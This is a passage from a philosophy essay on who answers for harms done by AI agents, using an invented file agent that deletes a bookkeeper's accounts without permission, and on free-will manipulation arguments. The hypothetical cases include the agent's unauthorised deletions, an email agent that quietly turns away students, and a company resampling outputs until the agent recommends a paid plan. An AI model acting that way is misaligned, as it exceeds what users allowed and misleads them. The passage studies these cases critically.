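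The accident reply therefore needs more support when the rate is known. Suppose a road authority leaves a sharp bend unlit and expects ten crashes there every year. Each crash may be an accident, but that doesn't explain why the authority left the bend unlit. Similarly, the developer can call the bookkeeper's loss a blameless accident only if it was reasonable to release the agent with that rate, those warnings and no way to restore files. If it was reasonable, having no one to blame is no more puzzling than when a well-performed operation fails. If it wasn't, the developer is to blame for taking the risk, so there is no responsibility gap.

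Gogoshin's reply does not depend on what the developer knew, and anyone who wants to reduce harm can start from a measured rate. The complaint about the concept also holds, because a single word like "gap" makes it easy to confuse control over the number of deletions with control over any one of them.

The many-hands reply still works, and a known rate makes the many-hands problem easier to solve. Particular people ran the test, read the result, and approved the release, and the bookkeeper could ask them for an explanation. It is less clear how to divide the responsibility if a deployer then ran the agent on folders that had no backup. But if a company can be responsible as a group, as Courtenage believes, the developer can be responsible for the release even if none of its employees did enough to deserve the blame alone.

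## The view that developers answer for the pattern of behaviour they produce

On this view, if the developer of the file agent is responsible for releasing it, the developer answers for the pattern of behaviour that its training produces, and for each deletion as part of that pattern. The developer couldn't foresee any one deletion, but based on the measured rate, it expected about 2,000 a year.

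On this view, the bookkeeper should ask why the developer released an agent that deletes a user's accounts once in a thousand times. People made that decision with the evidence in front of them, and they can defend it well or badly. If she asks why the agent deleted her accounts, the true answer may be that a random number came out a certain way. The view also applies to users who lost nothing. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer was just as careless towards a neighbour who made the same requests and kept all his files.

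### Releasing at 0.1% or at 0.02%

Suppose more training and testing would have cut the rate from 0.1% to 0.02%, leaving about 400 deletions a year. Whether the developer should have paid for this work depends on its price and on how bad the 1,600 deletions it would have prevented are. If the average deletion costs a user $250, another invented figure, the work would save users $400,000 a year. At a price of $150,000 a year, the developer has little excuse for not doing it. At $10 million a year, the developer would be spending $6,250 to prevent each $250 loss, and could reasonably decline.

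But an average can hide losses like the bookkeeper's. Suppose one deletion in a hundred destroys something irreplaceable. The extra work would then reduce such losses from 20 a year to 4, so its $10 million cost would come to $625,000 for each loss prevented. That may be too much to spend to save a set of accounts, but perhaps not to save medical records that a surgeon needs.

The developer also keeps whatever it saves by stopping at 0.1%, while users lose the additional files. So it matters whether users benefit enough from the agent to justify the risk. If people who clear their own disks delete something they needed once in 500 attempts, an agent with a 0.1% rate halves their losses, and holding it back for a year would leave them worse off. That would justify releasing it now, but it wouldn't justify leaving the rate at 0.1% if the developer could lower it cheaply.

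In ordinary usage, people are reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk with others' interests, and negligent if they overlook a risk that a careful person would have noticed. A developer that knew it could reduce the rate to 0.02% for $150,000 but released the system at 0.1% anyway was probably reckless. One that never measured the rate was negligent. One that took every precaution worth its cost and warned users plainly about the remaining risk was justified, even though it expected some of them to lose files.

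These verdicts depend on which options the developer considers. If the only alternative to a 0.1% rate costs $10 million, accepting that rate looks reasonable. It looks much less reasonable if the developer could have let users restore deleted files at little cost, which would make most deletions harmless at either rate.

### Beckers's definition

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) formally defines responsibility for an outcome, using a causal condition and an epistemic condition. He devised the definition for AI systems and assumes that a system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly. The definition fits a developer at least as well.

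The causal condition is that the action caused the outcome. Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that is sufficient for the effect. If two assassins' bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment, the victim would have died even if only one had fired, but both assassins caused the death because each shot was sufficient by itself. Beckers adds that there must be an alternative action that would not have produced the outcome by the same route. Otherwise, we might have to say that a man caused a death by holding his fire, because if he had fired, his bullet would have got there first and stopped someone else's from hitting. The file agent's release passes this test. The release, the bookkeeper's request and whatever made the agent go wrong were together sufficient for the deletion, and the other conditions weren't sufficient without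 the release.

The epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed before acting. An agent who does $a$ meets it if, by the agent's own estimate, some alternative $a'$ would have made the outcome $o$ less likely:

$$\Pr(O=o \mid [A \leftarrow a]) > \Pr(O=o \mid [A \leftarrow a'])$$

Here $[A \leftarrow a]$ means that the agent does $a$. The agent also meets the condition if $a'$ would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to be its cause. Beckers adds this for cases like a firing squad of ten, in which each member knows that the prisoner will die whatever he does. It also covers the familiar excuse of a developer who believes that a rival would otherwise sell the bookkeeper an equally dangerous AI agent. Holding back wouldn't make her files any safer, but the developer wouldn't be the one who caused the loss, so by this definition it is responsible if it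 releases its own agent.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility:

$$d = CS_e + \alpha \max(0, CS_{ac})$$

The first term, $CS_e$, is how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative that would have made it least likely. The second, $CS_{ac}$, is the corresponding difference in the probability of causing the outcome, and $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. The probabilities behind the first term depend heavily on which outcome we ask about:

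| Outcome | Release at 0.1% | Release at 0.02% | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes files on one given request | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| The agent deletes someone's files during the year | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0 |
| The agent makes more than 1,000 deletions in the year | almost 1 | almost 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative was to release at 0.02%, the first term is 0.0008 for the bookkeeper's loss and almost 1 for there being more than 1,000 losses. So the developer is responsible to a tiny degree for any one deletion and to a very high degree for the pattern. These results are consistent, since 0.0008 over 2 million requests comes to 1,600 more deletions. But 0.0008 would be a poor measure of what the developer owes the bookkeeper, because the developer could use the same reasoning to tell each of its 2,000 victims that it had hardly anything to do with their loss.

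If the developer could also have chosen not to release the system, that option always makes deletions least likely, so the developer is responsible for any deletion that a release leads to. Beckers can accept this because he treats responsibility as weaker than blame, which also depends on costs and on how good or bad the outcomes are. His definition therefore can't replace the comparison of costs. It also relies on the agent's own probabilities, so a developer that never ran a test and sincerely believed the deletion rate was zero would not be responsible. To hold that developer responsible, we would have to use the probabilities it ought to have had.

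### One choice or many

The release calculation adds up gains and losses over a year. A user with a single folder to clear might reason differently, and in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) argues that neither way of reasoning need be mistaken. She treats artificial agents that can't be responsible themselves as moral proxies, which make decisions on behalf of human beings. The moral proxy problem is the question of which human beings these agents represent. An agent might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have faced the choice, or for the designers and regulators who determine the choices of many such agents.

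Thoma imagines a rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose the first, and she finds this neither irrational nor immoral. A designer, though, might have to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the first accident would save 100 people, while always choosing the second would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Playing safe then seems unreasonable.

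The answers differ because the average advantage grows faster than the uncertainty as the number of choices increases. In one choice, the second accident offers an average advantage of 0.5 lives, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Over 100 independent choices, the average advantage is 50 lives, with a standard deviation of only 15. Thoma notes that AI designers usually aim for agents that maximise the expected value of some objective, which treats every choice as one of many. She thinks this tacitly settles the moral proxy problem in favour of the designer's perspective.

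Suppose the file agent's developer is considering a version that guesses which files it may delete and never asks for permission. It guesses wrongly once in a thousand requests, and each wrong deletion costs the user $250, an average of 25 cents a request. Answering a question takes 30 cents' worth of the user's time, so guessing saves users $100,000 over 2 million requests. The bookkeeper might still gladly pay 30 cents every time to keep her accounts safe, and if she loses them, she gets no share of that saving.

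Thoma sets aside the question of how risks are distributed among people, but it matters here. Asking spreads a small nuisance over everyone, whereas guessing puts the whole burden on 2,000 people. A developer who takes the wider view can consider this distribution as well as the totals.

Thoma thinks the problem makes it harder to say that designers and users share responsibility. If self-driving cars respect their drivers' caution and more people die overall as a result, it seems unfair to hold the designers responsible for the higher total. If designers instead make the cars minimise total deaths, it seems unfair to hold a driver responsible for a gamble she would have refused. Anyone we hold responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their own point of view, and we can't satisfy all these claims at once.

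The conflict is easier to resolve for files, because one user's settings needn't affect other users. The developer could let each user decide whether the agent asks before deleting files. The developer would then answer for the default and for the deletion rate under each setting, and a user who knew the rates would answer for her choice. If designers have to choose for people whose attitudes to risk they don't know, Thoma suggests adopting the most cautious reasonable attitude, which here would mean having the agent ask.

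### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the developer took every reasonable precaution, got the rate down to 0.02%, and the bookkeeper still lost her accounts. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the developer would still have to answer to her. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability because it doesn't require fault.

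Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers have an obligation to guard against hitting people, so the child's parents can demand an answer from him, even if he can only say that he did his best and it wasn't enough. Legal strict liability can make people pay compensation or face punishment however careful they were, whereas Kiener's driver can avoid blame by showing that he took care. But he still can't tell the parents that the accident has nothing to do with him.

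Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason to do something still applies after we fail to do it. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect the child still applies after the accident, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing he can do. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but doesn't claim to have proved it.

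David Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the driver made no error of judgment that he could correct. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that even someone who could not have prevented a harm at the time could have taken precautions against it earlier. This reply applies even better to developers than to drivers, since developers do nearly all their work to prevent deletions in advance.

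When an AI system causes harm, many people may be answerable in this way. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that makes a car speed up on clear roads, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car skids and crashes, which wouldn't have happened without both the software and the tyres. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash. Following Michael Zimmerman, he denies that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. Testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants may be answerable too, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the responsibility gap that others describe.

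He concludes from this that we can't in practice hold all these people answerable, but that it would be arbitrary and unjust to single some of them out. He suggests that someone could voluntarily take responsibility, which would allow others to hold that person answerable without injustice.

The second half of the dilemma seems weaker than he suggests. He allows that some people may have a stronger obligation to answer than others, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. The developer knew the rate and could change it for every user, so it isn't arbitrary for the bookkeeper to approach the developer first. She may also have to answer to her clients, if the accounts were theirs and she gave the agent the only copy.

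Sparrow and others who worry about responsibility gaps could object that they were looking for someone to blame, and Kiener has found only people who owe an explanation. Kiener asks why we would still need blame once everyone gives proper answers. One reply is that if the release was reckless, the bookkeeper may want the developer to admit that it wronged her. Kiener does allow blame when the answers reveal fault.

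Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, proposes a more selective rule for when nobody seems responsible. Responsibility should go mainly to people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised "prerequisite control", meaning that their earlier actions caused the situation to be out of control, and who expected to benefit personally from doing so. The file agent's developer meets both conditions because it released the agent to make money. Gong claims that, in theory, every supposed gap involves at least one party who meets them.

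There is something fair about making those who profit from a risk answer for it. But the bookkeeper also meets both conditions, since she handed over her files voluntarily and expected to save time, so the conditions alone don't justify putting the developer first. A charity that gave away the same agent, expecting nothing in return, would fail the second condition even though it exposed its users to the same risk. We could count satisfaction or a good reputation as personal benefits, but then the condition would exclude hardly anyone.

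### Tracking and tracing

Kiener and Gong say who should answer once control has gone. Supporters of meaningful human control want people to keep enough of it in the first place. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the term comes from a 2013 report on autonomous weapons by the organisation Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later developed it into a theory, drawing on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. Baum and colleagues describe its two conditions:

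- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour varies with the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would act differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to be morally responsible for what it does.

Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. In one of Baum and colleagues' examples, an agent handles email for a woman who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting it has a good reason, such as a full diary, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whose supervision is very important to her. The agent tracks the immediate reasons but misses her broader commitments, which is visible only in the pattern of its decisions.

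How well the file agent responds to its users' reasons depends on which requests it fails on, as well as on its 0.1% failure rate. An agent with the same small risk of failure on every request nearly always responds to those reasons, but one that fails on a certain kind of odd folder doesn't respond to the reasons of users who have such folders. Telling that agent that the folder had no backup might have made no difference.

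Tracing fails if nobody at the developer ran the tests or understood the results. Excusing the developer for that reason would be perverse, so the two conditions work better as a standard to meet before release than as a test of who is responsible afterwards. Baum and colleagues use them in roughly this way. They see the task as keeping risk morally acceptable, and argue for delaying the deployment of a high-risk agent that can't meet their oversight requirements.

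On this view, if something goes wrong because a user set careless rules for the agent or never checked its work, the user is at fault. If the rules were careful and the agent didn't follow them, the provider has to answer. So if the bookkeeper had told the file agent never to delete her accounts, and had checked its work sensibly, she could direct her complaint to the developer.

### Two equally careful developers

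Suppose two developers take equal care and release agents with the same deletion rate, but only one of the agents ever deletes anything important. If we hold that agent's developer more responsible, we seem to be blaming the developer for bad luck. This is a case of moral luck, in which our judgment of people depends on things they didn't control.

Luck hardly affects the yearly total when an agent handles 2 million ambiguous requests, but it matters more for smaller developers. Consider two developers whose agents each handle 1,000 such requests a year, with a 0.1% chance of a deletion each time. Each agent has about a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of causing no deletions that year, so one could easily destroy somebody's accounts while the other harms no one.

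If developers are responsible for the risk they impose, the two are equally to blame or equally blameless. But they differ in what they must answer for, because only one has a bookkeeper asking what happened to her accounts. Baum and colleagues accept that some luck remains, and regard it as part of taking on a role. One developer has to explain and apologise because of chance, but the bookkeeper didn't choose her bad luck either, and this burden is much lighter than undeserved blame.

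Developers can, however, share the cost of paying for the loss. Thoma reports an argument by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin that all users of self-driving cars should be held responsible as a group, because it is partly luck which cars get into dangerous situations. Developers could similarly pay into a common fund according to the risk they impose. They would pay five times as much per request for an agent with a 0.1% risk as for one with a 0.02% risk.

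Large numbers don't remove every kind of luck. The yearly total is predictable only if the deletions are largely independent of one another, which Thoma's calculations also assume. Suppose the agent fails on one rare kind of folder, and an update to a popular accounting program makes that kind common. Deletions might rise from 2,000 a year to 200,000, while an equally careful developer whose agent had a different weakness would see no change. The unlucky developer would be no more to blame than the other for having released its agent. But once it learned what was happening, it would be responsible for the risk it imposed by keeping the agent in use.

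## Whether leaving the choice to chance makes a difference

In most thought experiments about designed agents, the maker is certain of the result. Diana works out exactly what Ernie will do at thirty, and the neuroscientists know that Plum will kill White. The file agent's developer is not certain what the agent will do with any single request. If a maker's certainty is what takes away a designed agent's freedom, an agent might be free when its maker only makes an act likely. Several philosophers have tested this idea with stories in which the maker's plan could fail.

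### A plan that might fail

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what would explain Ernie's lack of freedom. If the explanation is only that earlier causes determine everything he does, Mele's first premise assumes the conclusion. If it is determinism combined with Diana's planning, then determinism by itself may be harmless, and ordinary people can still be free because nobody planned their lives. The third possibility is that Diana's planning alone makes Ernie unfree. In that case he should be unfree even in a universe where nothing determines his actions, and Kearns therefore describes such a universe.

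In this version, Diana again builds the zygote so that Ernie will perform a certain set of actions over his whole life. Because of how she made him, there is a small chance every few seconds that he becomes incapacitated. If that never happens, he does everything she planned, and by luck it never does. To use invented numbers, if the chance were one in a billion every five seconds, Ernie would have about an 83% chance of reaching thirty without becoming incapacitated. Diana would probably get what she wanted, but she couldn't be certain of it.

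Kearns thinks it is far from obvious that this Ernie is unfree. Even if he is, that doesn't help the zygote argument. Its second premise says that Ernie's origin doesn't differ significantly from an ordinary origin in a deterministic universe, and Mele defends this premise by relying on the laws of nature and the early state of the universe settling everything in both cases. In the new story, they don't settle everything. Perhaps Diana makes Ernie unfree by making him her tool, but that is no reason to think that determinism makes people unfree when nobody has made them a tool.

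Kearns also describes deterministic universes in which Diana's plan goes wrong. In one, she miscalculates, and Ernie's life turns out nothing like she planned. In another, a smaller miscalculation lets him discover the plan, and he rebels and lives quite differently. Kearns says only a committed incompatibilist would call either Ernie unfree, even though earlier causes determine everything he does. He suspects that people who excuse the original Ernie are reacting to the fact that Diana's planning was hidden and succeeded.

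This is a good objection to the zygote argument, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether chance restores freedom. In Kearns's indeterministic story, chance can only stop Ernie from acting. He can carry out Diana's plan or collapse, but he can never decide to do something else. Kearns concedes that this may be the best explanation of why Ernie is unfree, if he is unfree. Similarly, a file agent that crashed at random on one request in a thousand would be no freer than one that never crashed. A better test would involve an agent that could choose the other option.

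### Choosing again until the answer suits

Roger Clarke offers such a case in *How to Manipulate an Incompatibilistically Free Agent* (2012). Smith is deciding which eggs to buy. Brown, a mad scientist, wants her to buy eggs from battery-caged hens instead of the organic ones, which cost a bit more. He lets her decide, and she meets whatever conditions libertarians set for a free choice. If she picks the organic eggs, Brown wipes her memory of the choice and makes her choose again. He stops when she picks the battery eggs. Clarke claims that Brown never interferes with Smith's freedom as libertarians understand it, but that she isn't responsible for her final choice.

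Suppose Smith has a 10% chance of picking the battery eggs each time. Since she remembers nothing, each try is independent of the others, and the chance of at least one such pick in 30 tries is

$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

After 44 tries, the chance that Brown has succeeded at least once is about 99%. As long as the chance on each try isn't zero, he can get as close to certainty as he wants by trying more times.

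Cyr, in *Manipulation Arguments and Libertarian Accounts of Free Will*, argues that this isn't the usual kind of manipulation, since Brown hasn't changed Smith's values or desires and has only removed some of her beliefs about what she did earlier. Clarke says that Smith is bound to choose the battery eggs eventually, but Cyr replies that she could choose the organic ones every time, and that Brown has no way of guiding any of her choices. If she happened to pick the battery eggs on the first try, Brown would have done nothing to bring that about, and it would be odd to excuse her. Cyr isn't convinced that she has an excuse on later tries either, though we might blame her less if we knew that she had already chosen the organic eggs.

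Cyr seems to be right about the single choice, and Clarke is right that something has gone wrong. Smith can be responsible for a choice while Brown is responsible for making it the one that lasts. If she picks the organic eggs 20 times and the battery eggs once, and Brown keeps only the choice of battery eggs, anyone who sees only her shopping basket will have a false idea of what she is like, and Brown is to blame for that.

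Neither Clarke nor Cyr applies the case to AI systems, but a developer can do what Brown does without a memory eraser. Suppose a company wants its file agent to recommend a paid storage plan, and the agent does so in 10% of runs. The company's software runs the agent repeatedly, discards every answer that doesn't mention the plan, and shows the customer the first one that does. The software has a 96% chance of finding one within 30 runs. The company hasn't changed the agent's dispositions and doesn't control the result of any single run, but it almost completely controls what the customer reads, so it could hardly attribute the recommendation to the agent alone.

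Reinforcement learning also favours some attempts over others, but it then changes the model's weights. Brown never changes Smith, and her chance of picking the battery eggs is still 10% when he goes home. If he had drugged her so that she stopped caring about hens, he would be much more like the manipulators in the other stories. A customer who always sees the recommendation can't tell whether the company redrew the answers or retrained the agent, though only retraining changes what the agent is like.

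### Cyr's indeterministic Diana

Cyr wants a story in which the manipulator shapes the agent's values and the agent still meets every libertarian condition. Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers had already tried a story in which a neurologist kidnaps Jenny, a painter, and turns her overnight into the psychological twin of a computer hacker. She then steals a large sum from a bank. But some libertarians require a free agent to have the right sort of history, and they can say Jenny lacks it. Cyr therefore returns to Diana, who can shape an agent before the agent has any history to override.

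In his version, Diana lives in an indeterministic universe, knows its laws, and understands human genetics very well. She builds Ernie's zygote because she wants him to perform certain actions, ending with a particular act at age thirty. She can't deduce that he will perform them, but she can deduce that he will have ideal self-control and that, before he makes any morally significant decision, he will have exactly the beliefs, desires and values she wants. Those beliefs, desires and values make her plan possible, and more likely to succeed than if he had others.

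To avoid leaving the rest to luck, Diana often secretly puts Ernie in situations that her plan requires and that he would otherwise have avoided. On one occasion she makes him ill just before a party where he would have met the love of his life, because that meeting would have made the act at thirty unthinkable for him. She will obliterate him on the spot if he ever departs from the plan, but he never does.

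Libertarians disagree about where free action requires indeterminism. Event-causal libertarians think that events, such as an agent's having a certain reason, cause free actions without determining them. Agent-causal libertarians think that the agent, rather than any event, causes them. Non-causal libertarians think that the basic free acts, such as decisions, have no cause. Cyr takes one account of each kind and adds details to the story so that Ernie meets that account's conditions.

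| Account | What it requires | How Ernie meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Kane (event-causal) | Some undetermined choices by which the agent forms his own character | He sometimes has to choose between morality and self-interest, and these choices shape the traits that lead to the act |
| Timothy O'Connor (agent-causal) | The agent himself causes an intention to act for a particular reason | He causes the intention to perform the act for a reason he has |
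| Carl Ginet (non-causal) | An undetermined decision by a rational agent under no irresistible compulsion, which feels to him like his own doing | He is rational, nothing compels him, and his decision has this feel |

Cyr can then put any of these accounts into the following argument:

1. Intuitively, Ernie is neither free nor responsible when he performs the act.
2. According to the account, he is both.
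3. So the account is false.

Cyr doesn't accept the first premise himself, and he is no more inclined to excuse this Ernie than the original. He argues that someone who excuses the original Ernie needs a reason to treat this one differently.

The obvious reason to think chance makes a difference is that this Ernie could have done something else. Cyr answers that if this is what matters, the original story troubled people only because determinism seems to rule out alternatives. Compatibilists already had to deal with that problem, by arguing either that determined people do have alternatives or that they don't need any. Diana's plotting would add nothing to that problem. Ernie's alternatives are real even though Diana would destroy him if he took one, because she would do so only after he had chosen.

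One might also object that Diana can't be manipulating Ernie if she might fail. Cyr cites Neal Tognazzini, who thinks a libertarian would still worry about a manipulator who made an action only 99% probable, because the agent would seem to be at someone else's mercy. Cyr adds that the same holds at much lower probabilities if the manipulator will destroy an agent who does something else.

Cyr concludes that manipulation is not a special problem for compatibilists. It either shows that both compatibilist and libertarian accounts are wrong, which benefits only sceptics about free will, or it threatens neither. This conclusion is well supported, though manipulation is somewhat less of a problem for libertarians. If the zygote argument works, no one in a deterministic universe is free. Cyr accepts that his own argument doesn't extend to everyone in an indeterministic universe, because ordinary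 people don't have a Diana. A libertarian could therefore add a condition that rules out her kind of interference and still believe that most people are free. But compatibilists who give a soft-line reply do much the same, so manipulation still isn't a problem for compatibilists in particular.

The story's implications for a purely statistical influence are less clear, because Diana, like Brown, also makes sure that only the result she wants lasts. Suppose Ernie makes 20 important choices, and the values she gave him make each one 90% likely to go her way. He then has only about a 12% chance of following the whole plan ($0.9^{20}$), so the obliteration threat matters a great deal. If she only gave him his values and then left him alone, her position would be closer to that of a developer who has released a model, but readers might also find it easier to believe that he was free. Cyr's story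 shows that a chance of doing otherwise doesn't cancel a maker's influence, but it leaves open how weak that influence can get before the agent's choices are its own.

The story also suggests judging the file agent's usual behavior, asking first, differently from the deletion. Ernie does what Diana wanted, whereas the developer wanted the agent to ask first. If a maker's influence excuses an agent, it excuses the agent for doing what the maker wanted, which here would mean asking, and the deletion departed from that plan. Kearns's rebellious Ernie also departs from the plan and seems free, but he has a reason to rebel. If the bookkeeper's agent has the same small chance of deleting without asking on every request, it had no special reason to depart from the plan on hers.

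### Replaying a decision

Peter van Inwagen thinks that chance may take away control that an agent would otherwise have, which is a problem for his own libertarian view. He asks us to imagine Alice, who is deciding whether to lie or tell the truth, and whose decision nothing determines. God repeatedly returns the universe to its state one minute before she decided and lets it run forward again, and she lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes his imagined figures, 493 truths and 508 lies. Van Inwagen thinks that anyone who watched this would become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the next replay is no different from the original occasion, so her original decision looks like chance as well.

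Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, quotes the general argument behind this:

1. If indeterminism is relevant to free will, an agent's acts can be free only if they, or perhaps their immediate causes, are undetermined.
2. If an agent's acts are undetermined, how the agent acts is a matter of chance.
3. If how an agent acts is a matter of chance, the agent hardly has free will.

Van Inwagen believes that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out, so he thinks the argument must go wrong somewhere. He can't see where, and calls free will a mystery.

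Laura Ekstrom thinks he has confused two meanings of "chance". The word can mean that an event had a probability below 1. In that sense undetermined acts are certainly matters of chance, but it isn't clear why they couldn't be free. It can also mean that something happened without intention or purpose. Such events aren't free acts, but an undetermined act can have a purpose: Alice might lie to protect a friend.

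Shabo tries to state the worry without using the word. Clara has made a large bet on a machine that uses quantum effects to light either a red or a white lamp, with equal probability. Turning the key commits her to the bet. She doesn't know that scientists have put a device in her head that works half the time. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation so that she is equally likely to turn the key or refuse. When it doesn't, her own deliberation happens to leave her with the same odds. She therefore has a 25% chance of each of four outcomes, in which she turns the key or refuses and the device works or doesn't.

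Nobody thinks it is up to Clara which lamp lights once she has turned the key. Shabo argues that when the device works, whether she turns the key is no more up to her than which lamp lights. He then asks what makes it up to her when the device fails. If we replayed the scene hundreds of times, nothing before her choice would distinguish the runs in which she accepted on her own from those in which she refused. He grants that without the device she acts on her reasons, and with it she doesn't, at least not in the same way. But he thinks acting on her reasons doesn't give her power over which of them prevails when they compete.

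The frequencies in these stories don't prove much. If Alice was evenly torn and decided freely every time, we would still expect her to lie in about half the replays. Shabo's question about what makes the difference is harder to answer, and is a serious problem for anyone who thinks responsibility requires power over which of two undetermined options happens. But he passes too quickly over Clara's reasons. If she accepts the bet because she is greedy, we learn something about her that we wouldn't learn if the device had scrambled her thoughts. Someone who doesn't require that power, as many compatibilists don't, can hold her responsible in the first case and excuse her in the second.

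Moore, in *Libertarian Free Will and the Physical Indeterminism Luck Objection*, explains that most libertarians don't think indeterminism is enough for free action. Atoms decay indeterministically, and a sleeping woman might twitch because of a random event in her brain, but neither acts freely. Libertarians also want the agent, or the agent's reasons and efforts, to cause the act. Moore worries that undetermined physical processes in the brain may do all the causing. An agent has no control over how an atom decays in a distant galaxy, and it isn't obvious why she would have more control over a similar event in her head. Moore considers three recent libertarian replies and thinks that none succeeds as it stands, though he sees some promise in one reading of Kane's.

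This counts against the idea that chance could make a designed agent free. If a random number caused the file agent to make the deletion, the agent had no more control over it than Clara has over the lamp.

### Floridi and Sanders on machines that could have acted differently

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders are the best-known defenders of the claim that chance gives machines a kind of freedom. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which its state changes. They think such a system can be a moral agent, in the sense that it can do good or evil. Courtenage quotes them as saying that these agents are "free in the sense of being non-deterministic systems" and could have acted differently.

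They distinguish doing evil from being responsible for it, and say that a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, the file agent could have done something bad to the bookkeeper without being to blame for it. They would therefore agree with most of their critics about whom she should complain to.

Courtenage treats the claim as an objection to his own view that design works like covert manipulation, and gives two replies. The first is that a random selection of one action over another doesn't mean that the machine intended it. The second is that a woman who throws a die to decide whether to do something harmful is responsible for the result because she decided to throw the die and to act on the outcome. A machine makes neither decision, since its designers put in the randomness and made the machine follow it.

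He also argues that randomness affects only which option a machine takes, not which options it has. If a manipulator alters someone's mind so that he can think only of harming one of two people, letting a coin decide which one doesn't make him any freer.

The point about intention is convincing, but it seems less important that designers supplied the randomness. People didn't choose to have random processes in their brains, if they have any, and they can't decide to ignore them. If an unchosen source of chance were enough to make an agent unfree, it would make us unfree too. The important thing about the woman with the die is her purpose in throwing it, which would still matter if somebody had designed her.

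The point about available options needs some adjustment for language models, because softmax never gives a token zero probability. Training can only make some texts so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Courtenage could reasonably say that a system can't, in any useful sense, take an option with a one-in-a-trillion chance. But then whether a design leaves an option open is a matter of degree, which fits his concession that a very loose design might leave a machine free. His example is a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn from happy people how to do it. Any freedom that robot had would come from the looseness of its goal and wouldn't require a random-number generator.

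The temperature setting shows a problem with Floridi and Sanders's sense of freedom. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, the customer-service agent denies the request about four times as often at temperature 2 as at temperature 1. If non-determinism made the agent free, whoever ran the software could make it freer by raising the temperature, and take its freedom away by making the software always choose the top-scoring token. But the agent at temperature 2 is only less consistent, which its customers would be right to complain about. It has no better grasp of why it might deny a request.

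### What a random draw would have to contribute

An engineer can come close to running van Inwagen's replays. She can restore the file agent's weights, the bookkeeper's request and the folder, then run the agent 10,000 times with new random numbers. She should see about 10 deletions if the agent has the same 0.1% risk on every request, and nearly 10,000 if something about the folder caused the deletion.

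But in van Inwagen's thought experiment, God restores everything, including the source of the random numbers. If the engineer also matches the pseudo-random generator's state and the conditions on the server, the bookkeeper's accounts disappear in all 10,000 runs. The earlier runs differed only because the engineer started them from slightly different states, which would also make a fully deterministic system behave differently.

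Pseudo-random sampling makes a system hard to predict, but it doesn't give libertarians the open future they want. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction would be impossible even in a deterministic world with laws like ours. If they are right, a system's unpredictability doesn't show that its actions are undetermined.

Suppose the engineer replaces the generator with a device that measures physical noise, and that the noise is objectively random. The past would then leave the agent's future open. But the agent's outputs would follow the same probabilities as before, and neither its users nor its developer could tell from its behaviour that anything had changed. It would be strange if plugging in the device made the agent responsible for deletions that it wasn't responsible for before. Most libertarians can avoid this conclusion because they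 also require the agent to cause its action, and the device doesn't give it that ability. Keshet's objection that drawing a token isn't choosing applies equally to a token drawn with quantum noise.

A libertarian might find chance more useful if it comes earlier, while an agent is still thinking. Cyr stipulates in his story that what comes to mind when Ernie deliberates is undetermined. Something similar could happen in a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts, since each random draw affects what it writes next. On one run, a later version of the file agent might write that the folder has no backup, and on another it might not.

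The engineer could test whether that kind of chance contributes to a decision or merely interrupts one by stopping the agent partway through its reasoning, adding or removing the sentence about the backup, and letting it continue many times from each version. If the agent nearly always asks first when the sentence is there, and deletes files much more often when it isn't, the draws supply considerations that the agent responds to. If it deletes files equally often either way, the sentence had no effect on that choice.

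Even with a good result, a libertarian would want proof that the draws were objectively random and that the system, rather than the noise, caused what it did. Van Inwagen would add that it wasn't up to the agent whether it thought of the backup. A compatibilist would care more about whether the agent understood the reason it was responding to.

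## How much control a statistical influence gives

Building chance into an agent doesn't free it from its maker, as Cyr's indeterministic Diana suggests. But her story doesn't tell us how much control a maker has who only shifts the odds. The simplest measure is probability raising, the difference that an influence makes to the chance of an act. For an act $A$ and an AI system's training, it is

$$\Delta = P(A \mid \text{this training}) - P(A \mid \text{the alternative})$$

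The developer in the file case cut the rate of unauthorised deletions from 5% to 0.1%. If the agent always either asks first or deletes without permission, the chance that it asks rose from 95% to 99.9%.

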